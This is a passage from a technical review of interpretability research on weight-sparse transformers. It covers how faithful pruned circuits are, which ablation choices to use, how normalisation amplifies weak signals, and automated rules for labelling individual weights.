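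Gao and colleagues also examined randomly chosen nodes, a less selective sample than the nodes in the three circuits, and found them somewhat interpretable. But they note that such small models are unlikely to represent very complex concepts, so an interpretable node in a small model trained on Python is limited evidence that nodes in a much more capable model would be interpretable.

### Information in the size of an activation

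Even a node with one clear subject may need more than a yes-or-no label. The bracket circuit, for example, depends on how large channel 1249's activation is. In the numerical example above, the averages were 0.10 for short nested lists and 0.033 for long ones. The label "in a nested list" fits both values, but swapping them would change the model's prediction. Some attention keys also grow steadily through the context, which makes the head attend more to recent tokens. These keys are easy to describe, but reducing them to "on" and "off" would lose the information they carry.

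Gao and colleagues used a step-function test to measure how much the circuits depend on the exact values of their activations. They gave each node a lower and an upper level, and moved every activation to the nearer one. If a node has levels of 0 and 4, every activation below 2 becomes 0 and every other activation becomes 4. To choose the starting levels, they split each node's range at one quarter, one half and three quarters, averaged the activations on each side of each split, and kept the pair of averages that did the least damage. During training, they moved gradually from the original activations to the two-valued ones so that the levels could adjust.

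All the circuits had a task loss of 0.15 before their nodes were restricted to two values. Afterwards, the average loss was roughly 0.25 to 0.50, depending on the model. If the loss were the same on every prompt, the probability of the right answer would fall from 86 per cent to between 78 and 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing between the two options. The best models therefore kept most of their performance, while the worst lost most of their advantage over guessing.

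Gao and colleagues found that, among models with the same number of nonzero weights, those with more total parameters had smaller circuits and generally worked better with two-valued activations. Greater width therefore helps by both measures of interpretability. At a constant total size, more nonzero weights made the circuits bigger but generally easier to reduce to two values, so weight sparsity improves the first measure but generally worsens the second.

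Gao and colleagues do not explain the disagreement. A tight limit on edges may lead a model to put more information into each node. The node for list nesting, for example, has three levels. Two on/off channels could replace it, but they would need more connections. If the limit does have this effect, extra weight sparsity would produce smaller circuits whose nodes take longer to explain.

The larger circuits may also tolerate rounding better for reasons unrelated to concepts. If ten nodes contribute to a prediction, some of their rounding errors may cancel out, which can't happen in a circuit that relies on one node. Comparing circuits with equal numbers of nodes would help to separate these explanations. Until someone does this, an edge count alone is a poor guide to how well the nodes match simple concepts.

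### How the three tasks were chosen

Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks from their set of 20 because the circuits looked simple. That was a sensible way to test whether a person could understand any circuit completely, and the string circuit is close to completely understood. But the results can't show what proportion of circuits a person could understand, because the choice favours the most readable ones.

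The string-closing circuit, with 9 edges, is much smaller than a typical one. In the experiments that varied width and sparsity, pruned circuits averaged between about 500 and 4,000 edges. Some of the gap comes from the manual cleaning and from differences between the models, but reading a circuit with 1,000 edges is still a different task from reading one that fits in a small diagram. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero MLP weights at random instead of choosing them from simple circuits, only about 15 per cent of those in an OpenAI sparse model passed their strictest test for having a short, reliable description.

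The people who trained the models, and hoped to find readable circuits, also judged what each node means. A stricter study would select tasks at random, have two researchers interpret each circuit independently, and record their predictions before testing the model on new inputs. At a day or more per circuit, this would be feasible for 20 tasks but not for everything a model can do. Gao and colleagues expect that circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models would be extremely large, and that people may need automated tools to understand them. They also acknowledge that capable models might perform some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

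## Stress tests of the pruned circuits

A small, readable circuit can still misrepresent the model it came from. Jacob Drori tested for this in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), after repeating OpenAI's training and pruning on a smaller scale as part of an Anthropic fellowship. Some nodes in the replication behaved differently in the pruned model than in the whole model, so a label based on the pruned model would have described an artefact of pruning.

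### The replication

Drori trained four two-layer models on 2 billion tokens from the SimpleStories dataset of English stories. One model is dense and has 1.4 million weights. In the other three, 1 in 64, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 weights are nonzero, and each model has between 0.5 million and 1.3 million nonzero weights.

In the pronoun task, the model has to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". The prompts use five male and five female names. In the second task, a simplified form of indirect-object identification, the model has to complete "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him", matching the gender of the first name. In the third, it has to choose between a question mark and a full stop at the end of a short sentence.

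All three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on the two pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori did not give the models equal numbers of nonzero weights, and treats this comparison only as a check on the original result.

The circuits also looked interpretable. In the punctuation circuit, one value channel is positive on "why", "are", "do" and "can", and negative on pronouns. The head that uses it attends more to earlier words, so a sentence with "do you" produces a positive output and one with "you do" produces a negative output. This account of word order in English questions is plausible, but Drori read the activations from the pruned model, and the whole model may work differently.

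### A circuit for a meaningless task

Drori changed the target words in the pronoun task to test whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model had never learned. The correct continuation became "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05, or a probability of about 95 per cent for the target word. The real pronoun task needed around 10 nodes for a similar loss.

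The model represents the gender of names, and it has channels that raise the scores of "is" and "when". Pruning only had to find a set of nodes that connected the gender representation to those channels after everything else was removed. A network with 10,000 nodes has more than $10^{87}$ subsets of 30 nodes, so there are a great many candidates.

Drori had reason to suspect this because earlier research on vision tasks had found that similar masks could get good performance out of networks with random weights. The weights in those experiments are never trained, so everything the network can do comes from the choice of what to delete. (The lottery ticket hypothesis, which a reader of Drori's post brought up as a comparison, is a weaker claim because it allows the subnetwork to be trained.) If a mask can produce a skill from random weights, a low task loss after pruning is poor evidence that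 the original model had the skill in that form.

Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the meaningless task took three times as many nodes. Meaningless tasks could also serve as a control. If a circuit for one needs 30 nodes, a 10-node circuit for a real task probably isn't just an artifact of pruning, but a 40-node circuit might be. Pruning an untrained network with equally sparse weights would give a second baseline.

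The necessity test that Gao and colleagues ran should also detect circuits of this kind. A model trained on stories doesn't tend to write "is" after a sentence about Leo, so it already does badly on the meaningless task, and deleting the 30 nodes can't make it much worse. But the test is less useful when the model can do the task and the circuit does it differently from the full model.

### Missing attention and changed roles

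One pronoun circuit in the replication includes a second-layer head that, in the whole model, attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned circuit keeps the head's value channels but none of its queries or keys. With the queries and keys set to zero, every token has the same attention score, so the head averages over the prompt.

The circuit still works because the remaining value channels are strongly active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. Suppose the prompt has seven tokens and the value is 1 on the name and 0 elsewhere. A head that gives the name 90 per cent of its attention outputs 0.9, while one that attends equally to every token, as in the pruned model, outputs $1/7$, or about 0.14. The signal keeps the right sign but is about a sixth as strong. A researcher who read only the circuit would conclude that the model does not need to locate the name. Deleting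 these value channels would probably damage the whole model, so the circuit could pass a necessity test while leaving out how the model finds the name.

The roles of individual nodes also changed. Drori gives three examples:

| Node | Activation in the pruned model | Activation in the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1651, layer 0 (indirect-object task) | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
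| Attention output 244, layer 1 (indirect-object task) | Depends on the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| MLP output 1455, layer 1 (punctuation task) | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | At the last token, does not predict whether the sentence is a question |

Node 1651 is the mildest case. It distinguishes male from female names in both versions, though a person would label it a "female name" node in one and a "male name" node in the other. The other two cases are more serious because the concept that makes each node interpretable is missing at the position where the whole model would need it.

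Pruning can make a node detect a concept that it does not detect in the whole model. Suppose a node receives $g$, the gender of the first name, from one unit and $-g$ from another, together with some unrelated quantity $h$. In the whole model the two gender terms cancel, and the node carries only $h$. If pruning deletes the second unit and the source of $h$, the node carries only $g$ and becomes a perfect gender detector. That label is correct for the pruned model but does not apply to the original.

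These examples show that activations from a pruned model can mislead, but they don't show how often, because Drori selected them and doesn't report what share of nodes changed roles. OpenAI's case studies are partly protected from this problem because Gao and colleagues compared nodes with text from the whole training distribution, and their dilution attack on the bracket circuit worked on the unpruned model.

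In a more systematic check, Drori ranked every node in the model by how much the task loss rose when that node alone was ablated, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. All the circuits Drori looked at scored poorly. But the missing nodes were often active on most text in no recognisable pattern, and Drori suspects that they mainly keep later activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. If so, leaving them out of an explanation does little harm. Drori therefore doesn't trust this score as a measure of faithfulness.

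Other methods of finding circuits can produce shortcuts too. Drori expected attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another on a single prompt, to be more faithful than the pruned circuits, because the method for simplifying them does not directly minimise the task loss. Some of these graphs use cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to stand in for a model's MLP layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same behaviour. This shows that matching outputs does not guarantee a faithful circuit with transcoders either, though a toy model cannot establish how often the problem occurs in practice.

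### Two rules that fit the same prompts

The clearest failure came from prompts Drori had left out of the pruning data. Every prompt used to find the indirect-object circuit had one male and one female name. On such prompts, a model can choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. These two rules give different answers when both names have the same gender.

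| First name | Second name | Correct pronoun | Match the first name | Oppose the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | him |

When its choice was restricted to "him" and "her", the model with 3,072 residual channels gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on same-gender prompts. It must therefore have relied mainly on the first name. Drori pruned it 100 times with the same settings, varying only the starting values of the mask and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a task loss below 0.15. Many of those circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, so they had implemented the rule about the second name.

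The pruning data gave no reason to prefer the right rule. Adding same-gender prompts would have fixed this, because the ambiguity here is easy to see. But a researcher who doesn't yet know how a model does a task can't list all the rules that fit the prompts. The tasks in OpenAI's study could have the same weakness, since each pair of prompts differs only in a small detail.

The wrong rule may partly reflect the model's own computation. The model did better on opposite-gender prompts, getting 89 per cent right. Perhaps it relies mostly on the first name and slightly on the second. A circuit based on the second name would then capture a real but minor part of the computation and leave out the main part. Drori doesn't test this, and other differences between the prompts could also explain the gap.

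Gao and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation need not be faithful, and they cite earlier research that found similar problems. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, by Friedman and colleagues, is one of the papers they cite, and it concerns how simplified models behave on new data. A pruned network is a simplified model in this sense, and the 77 circuits show that a network's low loss on one set of prompts doesn't determine what it will do on another.

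### How normalisation amplifies a weak signal

Drori suspected that pruned circuits get by with so few nodes partly because of the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size just before the model calculates its output scores. For a stream with $n$ channels,

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}} .$$

Suppose 20 nodes in the whole model each write 0.1 in the direction that favours the correct word, for a total of 2. Suppose also that everything else in the stream has a length of 10. The length of the whole stream is then $\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.2$. Apart from a constant factor, the signal after normalisation is $2/10.2 \approx 0.196$.

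Suppose pruning keeps only one of the 20 nodes and removes most of the other content, leaving a length of 0.5. The signal is only 0.1, but the stream's length is now $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.51$, so the ratio $0.1/0.51$ is again about 0.196. One node therefore appears to be enough for a job that the model divides among 20.

The stream entering the final normalisation measured smaller in the pruned model, which supported the first part of this explanation. Drori then froze the normalisation by running the original model on each batch of text, saving the numbers by which it divided the activations, and using the same numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the remaining node's signal would then be $0.1/10.2$, or about 0.01, and the circuit would need many more nodes to reach the target loss. The real circuits did become much larger when the normalisation was frozen.

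Freezing the normalisation had a mixed effect on faithfulness. The resulting circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with 3,072 channels but worse in the model with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice of settings could explain the difference. Drori still thinks freezing is right in principle because it removes one way to cheat, but it clearly doesn't remove them all.

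OpenAI's procedure also fits a scale to the output scores after pruning. This scale is another source of amplification, and freezing only the normalisation would not remove it.

### Zero or mean ablation

An important difference between the replication and the original is how they ablate nodes. Gao and colleagues use mean ablation, whereas Drori set deleted nodes to zero after finding that this usually gave much smaller circuits for the same loss. In hindsight, Drori thinks mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes, which is a lot for matching a name to "he" or "she".

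People who have tried both zero and mean ablation disagree about their effects. One commenter on the post was surprised by the result and reported generally finding the opposite, with smaller circuits under mean ablation. Neither zero nor the mean is always the more natural replacement value. If a node is zero on three-quarters of tokens and 4 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes, while zero is its most common value. But setting thousands of nodes to zero also removes any constant amounts they were adding to the residual stream. The stream shrinks, and the normalisation then amplifies what remains. Mean ablation keeps the constant amounts, so it probably limits this effect without preventing it.

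The choice of ablation also "determines the task", according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. For indirect-object identification, the paper recommends mean ablation for finding the circuit that picks the right name once the context already calls for a name, and zero ablation for a broader version of the task. Averaging over the task's prompts keeps the information that a name comes next, while averaging over the whole training text, as OpenAI did, mostly removes it.

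*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes a third option, replacing a deleted component with the constant that gives the lowest expected loss. This avoids attributing damage to the component's removal when an unnatural replacement value caused it, and it produced smaller circuits with lower loss than earlier methods. Given Drori's results, though, a smaller circuit with lower loss is not necessarily a better explanation. Constants chosen to lower the circuit's loss could also hide what is missing from it.

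Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that unusual activations should rarely help a circuit. This is reasonable for a set of nodes chosen without regard to the result, but pruning searches for sets with a low loss, so it can find the rare combinations in which the unusual activations do help. Even if only one deletion in a thousand improved the score by accident, a thorough search would find many of them. Their necessity test gives some protection, but it can overlook errors in how a circuit works, as the missing attention pattern shows.

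Their better argument against activation patching is that it misses whatever the two prompts share. In one of their tasks, both prompts contain the same variable name, so patching would overlook the nodes that copy the name to the final token. Mean ablation forces the circuit to include those nodes. In early experiments, circuits found by patching got good scores more easily but were unsatisfying to read.

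Still, mean ablation would not have prevented all of Drori's failures. If a head's queries and keys are held at their averages, every position has the same key and therefore the same score, so attention is as uniform as under zero ablation. Gao and colleagues say that only some form of causal scrubbing would give full confidence in their circuits, which don't fully pass it.

Drori's models are also much smaller than OpenAI's, with two layers instead of eight, and were trained on stories instead of code. Each was trained together with maps to and from a dense model, although Drori expects this to make little difference. Because of these differences, the failures may not occur at the same rate in OpenAI's circuits. Drori concludes that the pruning algorithm is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. Drori recommends finding a good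 measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning to satisfy it, and then checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

### Ablations chosen by an adversary

Another commenter on Drori's post proposed changing the pruning method itself. Ordinary pruning compares the whole model only with a version that has every node outside the circuit removed. Two of the removed nodes can both be important but cancel each other out, so that removing them together does no visible damage.

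The indirect-object task shows how this could happen. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ stand for the genders of the two names, with $+1$ for male and $-1$ for female. Suppose that node $K$ adds $2g_1$ to the score of "him" relative to "her", node $A$ adds $3g_1$ and node $B$ adds $3g_2$. On prompts with opposite genders, $g_2 = -g_1$, so $A$ and $B$ cancel exactly. If the first name is male, the possible scores are as follows:

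| Nodes ablated | Score for "him" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 + 3 - 3 = 2$ | him, correct |
| $A$ and $B$ | $2$ | him, correct |
| $A$ only | $2 - 3 = -1$ | her, wrong |
| $B$ only | $2 + 3 = 5$ | him, correct |

Ordinary pruning would keep $K$ and discard $A$ and $B$ as irrelevant, because deleting both leaves the score at 2. In the proposed method, an adversary chooses which nodes outside the circuit to delete. The adversary would delete $A$ and keep $B$, and the wrong answer would show that $K$ alone is not enough.

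Deleting the outside nodes at random would also expose this error, because a coin toss for each node deletes $A$ alone a quarter of the time. Random deletion works less well when an error depends on many nodes. If the error appears only when ten particular nodes are deleted and ten others are kept, a random choice finds it about once in a million attempts. An adversary can search for such combinations directly by using gradients to increase the loss.

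The commenter says this also removes the need to freeze the normalisation. A circuit with a weak signal depends on the rest of the stream being small, and the adversary can keep the stream large by keeping other nodes active.

The adversary also needs limits. If it could choose a different set of nodes for every prompt, it might combine small, random effects until even a faithful circuit failed. The commenter's scheme makes it choose one set for a whole batch of prompts, so it can exploit only effects that recur across the batch.

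*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to parameter decomposition, which splits a trained model's weights into simpler components. Every set of components that includes all the important ones must be enough to compute the output. With $m$ unimportant components there are $2^m$ such sets, too many to check, so the researchers train against sets chosen by an adversary. An earlier version of their method used random sets. In the post announcing the paper, they report that the adversary seemed important for identifying which components really affected the output. They think this casts doubt on most other methods of finding subnetworks, including those that delete as many nodes as possible without changing the output.

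That description fits OpenAI's pruning fairly well. But the evidence behind it comes from a dense model with 67 million parameters, so we can't use it to estimate how many nodes a weight-sparse circuit would gain under an adversary. If the circuits grew as much as Drori's did with frozen normalisation, some might become too large to read. The 16-fold advantage over dense models could shrink or grow, depending on which kind of model has more cancelling nodes.

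### A stricter comparison in image models

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, built some of these lessons into a comparison of dense and pruned vision transformers, which are transformers that classify images. The study removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from trained models, retrained them, and looked for the circuit behind each of 100 image classes, such as American alligators. It made three changes to the usual extraction:

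1. A circuit has to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes. If the target were the correct label, pruning could reward a circuit for fixing errors that the model makes.
2. Each normalisation has to divide by at least as large a number as it does in the whole model, so a small circuit can't amplify its signal.
3. The circuits for a class are compared only after they have been trimmed to agree equally well with their own models, with an adjustment for agreement by chance.

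Under these rules, the circuits in the dense model contained 15.0 per cent of the nodes on average. The circuits in the four models pruned by Zhang's main method contained slightly more, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. They had about a third or a ninth as many weights, depending on the sparsity, but only because the pruned models had fewer weights everywhere. Measuring circuit size by edges would therefore have shown a large improvement that is absent when size is measured by nodes.

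When Zhang removed the limit on normalisation, the agreement score of the dense model's circuits fell from 0.78 to 0.63, while in the 90-per-cent-sparse models it fell only from 0.74 to about 0.70. A comparison without the limit would therefore have favoured the sparser models. The order of the training images also affected the difference in circuit size. On a subset of 20 classes, the circuits in one 90-per-cent-sparse model were 6.1 points larger than the dense model's when all the images of the class were shown first, but 1.5 points larger when the images were shuffled.

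Zhang also tested the circuits against a kind of damage not used to find them. Removing 70 per cent of the weights without retraining cut the dense model's accuracy on alligators from 92 to 48 per cent. Restoring only the deleted weights inside the alligator circuit returned accuracy to 92 per cent. Across all the classes, restoring a class's own circuit undid 81 or 93 per cent of the damage, depending on the pruning method, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42 per cent. This is good evidence that a learned mask can find nodes that a decision depends on. But 15 per cent of this model's nodes is about 11,000, far too many for a person to read.

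These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because Zhang, like Frankle and Bau, removed weights only after training. Zhang suggests that this explains the different outcomes. Under the same extraction rules, the question remains open for language models that were trained sparse.

### Whether different seeds give the same units

Drori's 100 runs varied the random seed of the pruning and kept the model fixed. The same model yielded circuits with opposite behaviour on new prompts, so a single pruned circuit is not a reliable description of the model. An easy precaution would be to run the pruning several times and keep only the nodes that recur, though this would not remove a shortcut that appears in most runs.

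If weight sparsity favours axes that match natural concepts, two sparse models trained on the same text from different random seeds should often develop the same units, whereas the units should often differ if they depend on which connections happened to survive. One could test this by running both models on the same text and pairing each node with the most similar node in the other model. Repeating the test on dense models would show how many matches to expect without weight sparsity, and repeating it on untrained sparse networks would show how many come from the wiring alone.

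Gao and colleagues report a related but much weaker result. The same tokens tend to be easy or hard for sparse and dense models to predict, and the two models' losses on individual tokens are about as strongly correlated as those of two dense models trained from different seeds. Losses can be correlated whatever units the models use, because some tokens are harder to predict than others. Matching units would be stronger evidence, but they still would not prove that the units are human concepts, since two networks could both learn a useful category that has no name.

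## Automated labelling of individual weights

The circuits in the last two sections all started from a task, and Drori's repeated pruning runs gave different results for the same task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use neither a task nor pruning. They pick single nonzero weights at random from a model's MLP layers and look for the text on which each one matters. They count a weight as interpretable if a short rule identifies that text and still works on new text.

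They tested four models. The sparse Python model comes from Gao and colleagues, and about 99 per cent of its weights are zero. The sparse story model comes from Drori's replication, and about 98 per cent of its weights are zero. The controls are Drori's dense story model and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. All the rates below are for nonzero MLP weights.

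### Writing a rule for one weight

The procedure is automatic and has five steps:

1. Set the weight to zero, and run the altered and the original model on the same text. At every token, compare their two predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.
2. Keep the tokens with the largest divergences, down to the point where they account for 90 per cent of the total.
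3. Show these tokens to a language model, with eight tokens of context on either side, and ask it for a short Python function that is true at such positions and false elsewhere. Repeat this until there are 100 candidate rules.
4. Score every candidate by restoring the weight only where the rule is true, and keep the best.
5. Score the winning rule again on text that the language model has not seen.

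For one weight in the Python model, the winning rule is true when the current token is "import" or "from". Setting this weight to zero raises the average loss by 0.00042 nats per token. If 1 token in 200 were "import" or "from", and the whole increase came from those tokens, their loss would rise by an average of 0.084 nats each.

OpenAI has not released the model's training text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used CodeParrot, a public collection of Python code. The model's loss is 2.34 on CodeParrot, 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, so CodeParrot is a reasonable substitute. Using it may still make the weights look less interpretable than they are. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) labelled the same model's neurons and residual channels in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. They found that ordinary Python files contain many comments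 and names that were not in the model's training data, and they could not make sense of the strongest activations on such files until they replaced the unfamiliar words.

### Recovery, inverse and coverage

Let $\text{CE}_0$ be the cross-entropy loss of the intact model and $\text{CE}_\varnothing$ the loss with the weight set to zero everywhere, so that the weight's total effect is $\Delta\text{CE} = \text{CE}_\varnothing - \text{CE}_0$. For a rule $f$, let $\text{CE}_f$ be the loss when the weight is present only where $f$ is true, and $\text{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is present only where $f$ is false. Then

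$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_f - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}}, \qquad \text{inverse}(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\neg f} - \text{CE}_0}{\Delta\text{CE}},$$

$$\text{score}(f) = \min\big(\text{recovery}(f),\ 1 - \text{inverse}(f)\big).$$

Suppose the loss is 2.3400 for the intact model, 2.3404 with the weight set to zero, and 2.3401 with the weight restored where the rule is true. Restoring the weight there undoes 0.0003 of the 0.0004 increase, so recovery is 0.75. If restoring the weight everywhere else instead gives a loss of 2.3403, the inverse is 0.25 and the score is 0.75, which is the threshold for calling a weight interpretable.

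The rule must also be true at no more than half of all positions. This limit, called the coverage cap, excludes labels such as "any token". A rule that is true at random on a share $p$ of positions should score about $p$, so under the cap such a rule should score at most about 0.5.

The cap matters more than the inverse. Setting a final-layer weight to zero at one token affects only the prediction at that token, so the effects inside and outside the rule add up to the total. Recovery and inverse therefore add up to exactly 1, and the score is just the recovery. In earlier layers, attention can carry the effect to later tokens, but the sums in the printed examples are still close to 1 (0.96 and 0.10 for one weight, 0.79 and 0.19 for another). So the inverse excludes very few rules that would pass on recovery alone.

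A more serious weakness is that gains and losses can cancel. If a weight improves some predictions outside the rule and worsens others by the same total amount, removing it there leaves the average loss unchanged. The rule then has a recovery of 1 even though the weight affects predictions throughout the text. This is a realistic worry because Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied the direct connections between tokens, learned features and outputs in a one-layer dense model, and found that a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't cancel in this way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim use it to find the tokens but not to score the rules. Checking what share of the divergence falls inside the rule would avoid the problem.

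### How many weights pass

To test whether the rules hold on new text, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim split each collection of text into 12 slices. The language model writes its rules from one slice, and the best rule is then rescored on the others. To count towards the strictest rate, which they call robust, a weight must average at least 0.75 across ten new slices, with scores that vary little enough to rule out a lucky result.

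| Model | Rule scored on the text it came from | One new slice | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Measured on the text that produced the rules, the proportion of interpretable weights in the sparse story model is less than twice that in the dense one. By the robust rate, it is more than six times as high. Much of the apparent interpretability of the dense models was therefore due to chance.

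The fall from 35 to 15 per cent in the Python model is harder to explain, because its rules did almost as well on one new slice as on the original text. Part of the fall may come from sampling. The standard errors are 3.9 points for the first figure and 1.7 for the second. If these are ordinary sampling errors, they correspond to about 150 and 440 weights, so the two rates may describe different samples.

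The published summaries use other figures. In the abstract, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31 per cent of weights are interpretable. This range matches no column of the table, and they don't explain how they calculated it. The closest figure elsewhere in the paper is "up to 20–30%", but it covers only weights with a high impact on the loss. A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, which are clearly the rates for one new slice. The robust rates, 15 and 9.6 per cent, are the safest to rely on because their definition is stated and they are the least affected by chance.

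Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also measured how much a weight's score depends on the slice. Scores vary across weights partly because the weights differ and partly because of noise. Reliability is the share of this variance that is not due to noise. If the variance is 0.10 and noise accounts for 0.01 of it, reliability is 90 per cent. Reliability was around 85 to 90 per cent in the sparse models and 47 per cent in Pythia.

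High reliability doesn't mean that the rules are good, since a rule that scores 0.3 on every slice is perfectly reliable. We'd also expect low reliability if nearly all of Pythia's weights are about equally hard to explain, because the real differences between their scores would then be small relative to the noise. The figure supports the claim that scores in sparse models are stable properties of the weights, but it adds little to the comparison of how many weights are interpretable.

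### Weights with a large effect

The effect of removing one weight ranges from more than 0.001 nats to less than 0.000001. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with an effect of at least 0.0001 nats are robustly interpretable, well above the overall rates.

This is partly because recovery is a fraction with the weight's total effect in the denominator, so a small error in the loss changes recovery far more when the effect is small. An error of 0.000001 changes recovery by 0.0025 if the total effect is 0.0004, but by 1 if the total effect is 0.000001. For weights with the smallest effects, a rule can therefore pass or fail by chance. More data would help, but it might take a great deal more. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens to estimate whether each connection in a sample helped or hurt on average, even though their whole model has only 2.9 million parameters.

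Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest that another reason may be that low-impact weights have roles a short Python rule can't describe. The scores don't show which explanation is right, because a weight with a clear role but noisy measurements fails in the same way as a weight with no clear role.

Dense models have very few high-impact weights. The story model has a handful in this range, and the Pythia sample has none. (Apple's *The Super Weight* describes single parameters in larger models that can destroy the model's ability to write coherent text if altered, but a random sample would almost never include one.) Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models do better within every range of impact, but at the high end their comparison includes very few dense weights.

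If removing one weight noticeably changes the predictions, that weight has a function that the others don't duplicate. In a dense model, the same function may be spread over hundreds of weights, each with an effect too small to measure. The per-weight test would reject all of them even if their combined function were simple.

### What the rules look like

Most of the rules check whether a single token is a digit, a lowercase fragment from the middle of a word, or a member of a short list. A smaller number check a neighbour, for example whether the previous word ends in "-ed". Few involve more than two or three adjacent tokens. Rules for dense models are about as long as those for sparse ones, so the difference in rates isn't due to the language model writing more elaborate rules for sparse weights.

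Some weights need rules that use earlier tokens as well as the current one. One weight in the string-closing circuit keeps the model from predicting a closing quote while a string is still open. When the rules could use only the current token, the best of them scored $-0.98$, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Rules that could also use tokens up to eight positions back reached 0.83. Scores also vary among the input weights of the two quote neurons that Gao and colleagues had already interpreted by hand. Most of those shown score above 0.9, but one scores 0.34 and another 0.

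Labels for single weights can add detail to the description of a neuron. For example, "detects digits" is a fair summary of one neuron, judging by its activations, but the neuron builds that category from smaller ones. Each of its nine nonzero input weights has its own rule. Some rules pick out tokens with one digit, others pick out tokens with two or three, and the rest are more general.

Inputs can also work against each other. A neuron in the sparse story model has its highest activations on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights, of which Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 strongest:

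- Six respond to speech verbs and raise the activation.
- Three lower it on words such as "thought" and "believed".
- One responds to "would" and "could".
- Seven respond to commas and full stops.
- Three have narrower triggers, such as the word "as".

Some of these labels fail the test. The rule for "would" and "could" recovers only 27 per cent of its weight's effect. The group labelled as mental verbs also contains "thanks", so the label does not fit every word in it.

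### Whether such rules are concepts

Any Python programmer would recognise "import or from" as a category, since both words introduce code from another file. Another rule checks whether the token is one of the fragments "th", "ode" and "b". This rule is just as short and could predict a weight's effect just as well, but it doesn't match any concept that people have a word for. The score doesn't distinguish between these rules, so the share of weights that match a human concept must be lower than the share that pass, by an amount that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim don't report.

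The digit rules are somewhere in between. How many digits a number has is a good concept, but the rules apply to tokens, and the tokenizer may split a long number into several of them. The category of a weight for three-digit tokens could therefore reflect the tokenizer as much as what the model has learned about numbers.

The test can also fail weights whose role is obvious to a reader. A Python rule about nearby tokens can't express meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and can't easily track something across a long text, so a weight that depended on such a concept would fail. A weight that acts as a constant and matters everywhere would also fail, because the coverage cap excludes the only correct description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore describe their rates as a lower bound on what the method could find. Most successful rules concern single tokens partly because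 of the kind of rule they asked for.

Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Two weights that matter only after "import" would get the same label, even if one makes a module name more likely and the other makes a bracket less likely.

Readable weights also do not imply monosemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to both academic citations and Korean text could have one input weight for each, and both weights would count as readable. Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the Python model, where one neuron is strongly negative on the function `sorted` and strongly positive on the keyword `for`. They label the two directions separately and warn that their labels have not been fully validated.

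The labels depend on who or what writes them. Lin and colleagues found that general-purpose labelling programs described units in the Python model as "snippets of code", so they wrote a program for Python, which gave labels such as "for loop and its iterable". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used four language models to label the same weights. The share that passed differed by up to about 30 percentage points and was higher with stronger models, but the sparse and dense models ranked in the same order with all four. The ordering is therefore much better established than any one percentage, and the percentages will probably rise as language models improve.

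At present, about 85 per cent of the nonzero weights sampled from the Python model, and 90 per cent of those from the sparse story model, have no robust rule. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of all parameters in these models can be explained, but they count the zeros, which need no explanation. If 99 per cent of a model's weights are zeros, 99.15 per cent of them count as explained when 15 per cent of the nonzero weights have a robust rule, and 99 per cent when none do.

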